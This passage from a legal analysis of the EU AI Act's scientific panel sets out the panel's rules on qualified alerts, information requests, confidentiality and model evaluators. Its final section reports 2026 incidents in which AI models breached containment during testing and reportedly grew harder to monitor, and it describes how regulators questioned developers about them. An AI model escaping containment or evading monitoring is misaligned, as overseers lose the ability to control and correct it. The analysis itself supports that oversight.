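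The restriction sensibly stops members from creating paid work for themselves, but the Commission could also have done this by paying for an alert only once a majority of the panel had approved it. Under the present rule, members have a financial reason to answer the AI Office's questions but not to raise their own. This may matter more to self-employed members than to professors with secure salaries.

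Members working on their own initiative may also find it harder to get information. Only an appointed rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a provider, and members cannot appoint a rapporteur themselves.

The AI Office can solve both problems by adopting a member's idea as its own request. At the November meeting, it presented its priorities and invited members to suggest topics for discussion. If the Office takes up a suggestion, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and pay for the work. Otherwise, members may go ahead without pay and probably without access to the provider's documents.

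### Does the Commission have too much control?

Despite the AI Act's ban on instructions, the Commission can influence the panel's advice by choosing the questions and the people who answer them. The Commission also has an interest in some of the answers. For example, an alert about a model that the AI Office has already examined could suggest that the Office missed something.

There are good arguments for central coordination. Sixty experts with other jobs would struggle to divide the work themselves, and the AI Office knows which investigations are open and what it needs to find out. The *D & A Pharma* judgment is another reason for the Commission to check who works on each file.

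These arguments justify the Commission's control over assignments better than the secretariat's veto over the rules of procedure. The secretariat needs a say in rules that commit its staff or budget, but there seems to be less reason to require its approval for the panel's quorum or voting method. The AI Office also provides the Board's secretariat, but under the Board's rules of procedure it attends meetings without taking part in votes (European Commission, 2024).

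The panel still has more freedom than the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the Commission before the AI Act existed. Under its rules, that group acted "at the request of DG CONNECT", the Commission department that now includes the AI Office. The department could also replace a member who missed two meetings in a row. The Implementing Regulation has no such attendance rule.

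It is too early to tell how much the panel will use its freedom. Its special meeting on 9 October 2026 covered incidents in which companies lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves. In November, members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The European Commission's account mentions no task that members started on their own initiative.

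### Hearings and publication

The panel may hold hearings with stakeholders to gather evidence. If at least three members request a hearing, the Chair may ask the secretariat to organise it, but does not have to. Article 7(5) does not specify whether the secretariat may refuse. The 2025 call allows hearings only "in agreement with the Secretariat", which is probably another remnant of the draft. The final text does not include this condition, which makes it more favourable to the panel.

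Article 12 requires the secretariat to publish members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the participation in hearings and their conclusions, and the panel's opinions and recommendations. The Future of Life Institute had asked for more:

| FLI's request | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Consult civil society, academia, industry and others when preparing recommendations, opinions and alerts | No duty to consult; hearings are optional |
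| Publish the attendance list, agenda, minutes and conclusions of hearings within two weeks | Publish participation and conclusions "without undue delay" |
| Publish alerts without identifying the model or provider | No express duty |
| Publish the panel's priorities for each new term | No express duty |
| Publish the duties of rapporteurs and contributors | No express duty |

FLI argued that publication would let outside researchers check the panel's risk assessments and build on them. It pointed out that the European Board for Digital Services, which advises on the EU's rules for online platforms, already has to publish agendas, minutes and attendance lists. The case for publishing minutes of hearings is strong, since stakeholders already know what they said there. Publishing alerts is more difficult, because readers might recognise even an unnamed model from its unusual abilities, and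 a detailed alert could show attackers how to misuse it.

Draft Article 7 listed "recommendations, opinions, or qualified alerts" separately, which weakens the argument that an alert is a kind of opinion and that the secretariat would therefore have to publish it. A journalist or researcher could still request an alert under the EU's general law on access to documents, although that law has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

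The secretariat may withhold opinions and recommendations where publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union", a term the Implementing Regulation does not define. The AI Office is half of the secretariat, so it helps decide whether the public can read advice that may criticise its own work.

### Confidentiality

Article 13 prohibits experts from revealing confidential information they learn through the panel. Each member signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work. Members must also follow the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive information. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires them to maintain professional secrecy even after they leave.

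The duty covers confidential information, not a member's opinions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the panel, often speaks publicly about the dangers of AI. Under Article 13, he can continue to do so, and can criticise the AI Office's published decisions, as long as he does not disclose what he has learned in confidence.

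## How does the panel issue an alert, obtain information or help national authorities?

The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model by issuing a qualified alert, which needs the votes of more than half of the panel's members. It can also ask the Office to obtain information from the model's provider if a third of the members support the request. The AI Office decides how to respond to alerts and requests, and whether national authorities get help from the panel.

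### Grounds for an alert

Article 90 of the AI Act allows an alert if the panel has "reason to suspect" that:

- a general-purpose AI model poses "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level; or
- a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The wording is unchanged from 2024 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act.

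The panel needs only "reason to suspect", so it does not have to prove its case. The first ground requires a concrete risk, so a general worry about powerful models would not be enough. The Article 51 ground requires no evidence of danger. For example, members might work out from a company's technical report that a model exceeded the Act's computing threshold and that the company never told the Commission.

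An alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel may add anything else it considers relevant, including information that members gathered themselves.

### The vote and the two-week deadline

Under Article 18 of the Implementing Regulation, an alert needs "at least a simple majority of the members", which means 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel may add "more specific procedures" in its rules of procedure. This probably does not allow a higher threshold, since a larger majority is not really a more specific procedure, but the words "at least" could support the opposite reading.

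The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which the AI Office must provide. The interface must also let users correct, modify, withdraw or close an alert.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. If it decides to act, it must first inform the Board but does not need the Board's consent. After consulting the Chair, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides not to act, it must close the alert.

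The two weeks run from the day the AI Office receives a complete alert. If the Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it, and the two weeks then start again. The Implementing Regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask. The same rule applies to information requests and to requests from national authorities, so a request for more information can delay any of the three deadlines.

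The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses an information request or a national authority's request for help. Article 19, on alerts, contains no such duty, so the Office could close an alert without explaining why, even if 31 experts had supported it. It would be unwise for the Office to treat its own advisers that way.

Article 19 also works badly for alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. The natural response is to classify the model, but classification is not one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93. Read literally, Article 19 would require the AI Office to close the alert if it classified the model, as the panel wanted, but took none of those measures.

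### What can follow an alert?

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the Board, to evaluate the model. The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular" after an alert on the first ground.

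Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the strongest of these powers on 11 September 2026, when he said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An alert does not oblige the Commission to do any of this.

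### Obtaining information from a provider

Panel members must go through the AI Office to obtain information from a company. Under Article 15 of the Implementing Regulation, the rapporteur for a task sends the AI Office a request, which at least one third of the panel must first have authorised (20 members on a panel of 60).

The request must name the rapporteur and contributors and state its purpose. It must also show that:

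- the rapporteur cannot carry out the task without the information;
- the amount, scope, level of detail and type of information do not exceed what the task requires.

The requirement to show that a refusal "will prevent" the rapporteur from doing the task is strict. A rapporteur who could still write a weaker opinion from public sources might not meet it, although the AI Office will probably not interpret the requirement so literally.

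The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the provider's trade secrets. Even if it agrees, Article 16 provides only that it "may" prepare a request for the Commission to send. Recital 12 uses "should", which gives the panel some support, but the article prevails. The AI Office must regularly report to the Board on the requests it receives and its decisions.

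If the provider supplies the information, only the rapporteur and contributors may see it, through secure means and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

These restrictions create a problem when the panel votes on an alert. If the best evidence is in the provider's files, at most three members will have read it, and at least 28 others must vote for the alert based on what those three can tell them. The Implementing Regulation does not specify how much the rapporteur may pass on to the other members.

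### A hypothetical alert

Suppose a member of a 60-person panel tests a newly released model with systemic risk and finds that it can break into software used by hospitals in several EU countries. She wants to see the provider's security tests before asking the panel for an alert. The AI Office takes up her idea, so the Commission can appoint her as rapporteur. The dates below are invented, but the thresholds and the AI Office's deadlines come from the Implementing Regulation.

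| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The Commission appoints her as rapporteur, with two contributors |
| 8 February | 20 members authorise an information request, and she sends it |
| 22 February | The AI Office approves the request on its last permitted day, and the Commission gives the provider two weeks to answer |
| 8 March | The provider answers, and the three experts start reading |
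| 22 March | 31 members vote for an alert, 14 vote against and 15 do not vote; the panel sends the alert |
| 31 March | The AI Office asks for more detail about one of the tests |
| 7 April | The panel supplies the detail, which makes the alert complete |
| 21 April | The AI Office's deadline, which would have been 5 April without its question |

On 21 April the AI Office informs the Board that it intends to evaluate the model. Six weeks have passed between the information request and the alert, and another month between the alert and the decision. The member could have avoided most of the six-week delay by relying on her own tests, since the panel does not have to request information before it issues an alert. With one vote fewer, the alert would have failed even though 30 members voted for it and 14 against.

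Members from outside the EEA cannot reach the threshold for an alert or an information request alone, because they can hold at most 12 of the 60 seats. With all 12, they would need the support of at least 19 EEA nationals for an alert and at least eight for an information request. The current panel has 11 members from outside the EEA, who would need at least 20 and nine. The EEA nationals could reach both thresholds without them.

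### Arguments over votes, deadlines and secrecy

The October 2024 draft required a qualified majority for an alert, but the final text requires a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute had recommended a simple majority, arguing that the draft's threshold was unnecessarily high because an alert does not automatically lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk. It also warned that the panel might miss important risks through deadlock or long deliberation.

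The Future of Life Institute's argument against a higher threshold is stronger than the case for one, because the AI Office checks every alert before it acts on a provider. A simple majority is also harder to reach than it sounds. If only 45 of the 60 members vote, the 31 votes needed are 69 per cent of those cast. A higher threshold would still have some merit, since an alert can have serious consequences for a company, as recital 10 acknowledges, and the AI Office would find it harder to dismiss a warning supported by 40 experts than one supported by 31.

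ICCL noted that the draft set no deadlines for the AI Office and asked for a maximum time for handling the panel's requests. The final text sets the two-week deadlines. The Commission does not explain in the recitals why it added them or lowered the voting threshold, so it is unclear how much either submission influenced the final text.

The Commission did not adopt two of ICCL's other requests, one of which was to publish the AI Office's decisions on the panel's requests, with reasons. The Future of Life Institute similarly wanted a public summary of each decision on an alert. Under the final text, the panel learns why the AI Office refused an information request and the Board receives regular reports, but the public has no right to see the reasons or the reports. Publishing a delayed summary without the provider's name would have been a reasonable compromise.

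ICCL also wanted to delete the references to trade secrets from the rules on information requests, arguing that members' duty of professional secrecy already protected companies, but the Commission kept them. Deleting them might have changed less than ICCL hoped, since Article 78 of the AI Act separately protects trade secrets. Still, the AI Office can easily cite the references to refuse a request, and it seems excessive to consider trade secrets twice, first when deciding whether to ask the provider and again when deciding whether three experts bound by secrecy may read the answer.

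### Panel members as model evaluators

Article 92(2) of the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. These evaluators work for the Commission, not for the panel, and may get far deeper access to a model than a rapporteur who reads documents.

The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. They have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must normally recruit evaluators through a public call or a procurement procedure, but it can appoint panel members directly. It may request access to a model's source code and weights, and to everything the provider's own employees can use, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation.

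The Commission checks the independence of evaluators more closely than that of ordinary panel members. It must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluation work for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An expert who is independent enough to sit on the panel may therefore fail the check for evaluating a particular model.

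CCIA Europe, the Brussels branch of a trade association for technology companies, responded to both the consultation on the panel (CCIA Europe, 2024) and the draft rules on evaluations (CCIA Europe, 2026). In the second response, it objected to any use of panel members as evaluators. It argued that the AI Act does not give the panel the task of evaluating models, and that appointing its members directly raises concerns about impartiality. It wanted evaluators independent of the Commission and the Board, chosen through open procurement.

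The legal part of this argument is weak, because Article 92(2) names the panel. The concern about impartiality is more serious. A member could vote for an alert about a model and then be paid to evaluate whether the alert was right. The rule on evaluators in the 2025 Implementing Regulation would not prevent this, since it covers only evaluations that could affect a member's current panel task. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing members who had not worked on the alert or voted for it.

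CCIA Europe also complained that providers could not formally object to an evaluator, even though they might know of the person's ties to a competitor. The final text allows providers to submit reasoned observations, but the Commission may end an appointment on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. A company with grounds for doubt but no proof would find that standard hard to meet.

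The 2026 regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure if the matter is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. The strongest argument from CCIA Europe, a trade association, was that the AI Act gives such a power only for AI systems, and that an implementing act cannot create a new one for models. The Commission kept the power. It can cite Article 93, which already allows it to restrict a model, but a provider could reasonably ask a court whether that article covers an order made before the Commission has opened proceedings.

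A provider facing a fine may not be able to see what the panel told the Commission. Its right of access to the file excludes the panel's internal documents and correspondence, although the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The exclusion probably also covers qualified alerts, which would make it harder for the provider to find out whether a panel member with a conflict of interest had influenced the case.

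### Support for national authorities

A market surveillance authority that wants the panel's help must apply to the AI Office. Under Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation, it must state the purpose of its request and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. An authority investigating a recruitment program, for instance, might ask for experts who can test whether the program treats older applicants unfairly.

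When a national authority requests the panel's help, the AI Office considers the panel's capacity and whether all member states will have fair access to it. If the Office approves the request, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. The authority does not need a panel vote.

Article 14 was probably not in the October 2024 draft. ICCL's submission refers to the rules on information requests as Articles 14 and 15, but they are Articles 15 and 16 in the final text, while the numbering up to Article 13 is unchanged. In November 2024, the Actuarial Association of Europe complained that the draft focused too much on general-purpose models, since the AI Act also gives the panel tasks in market surveillance and cross-border cases. Article 14 addresses part of this complaint, though there is no evidence that the association prompted it.

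In their submission, they also asked whether the panel could issue opinions and recommendations without the AI Office's review. The final text neither requires nor expressly rules out such a review.

Member states may have to pay for the experts' help. Article 69(2) of the AI Act originally required the implementing act on the panel to set the structure and level of the fees. The Implementing Regulation contains no fee schedule, so a member state could have disputed a bill. The Digital Omnibus replaced the fee rule in July 2026. The Commission had proposed charging member states the same rate that it pays the experts, which would make a separate schedule unnecessary.

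The experts themselves may not be paid for this work. Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation provides a fee for tasks "requested by the AI Office", but here a national authority makes the request and the AI Office only approves it. The Commission could solve this by treating an approved request as its own.

National authorities can also ask the EU's AI testing support structures for technical advice under Article 84 of the AI Act. If their problem lies in a general-purpose model, Article 88 lets them ask the Commission to use its own powers.

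### The loss-of-control incidents of 2026

The Commission first used its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Several AI companies had disclosed security incidents involving their models a few weeks earlier.

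On 9 October the panel held its special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, took part.

After the meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission says the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and describe what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

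This appears to have been ordinary advice to the AI Office, not a request by the panel under Article 15. The rules on access cover only information that the Commission obtains at the panel's request, so members who helped write the questions have no express right to read the answers, though the AI Office may choose to share them.

As of 6 December 2026, no qualified alert was publicly known. The panel may have issued one in confidence, since the Implementing Regulation does not expressly require anyone to publish alerts. Or it may have seen little need for one while the AI Office was already investigating the incidents.

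An alert about a model that escapes during testing could also face the objection that the AI Act does not cover the model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents raised this question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 90 allows alerts only about general-purpose AI models. The exclusion should not apply if the company has already released the model. The panel would have a weaker case for an unreleased model, even if the escape had caused damage in the EU.
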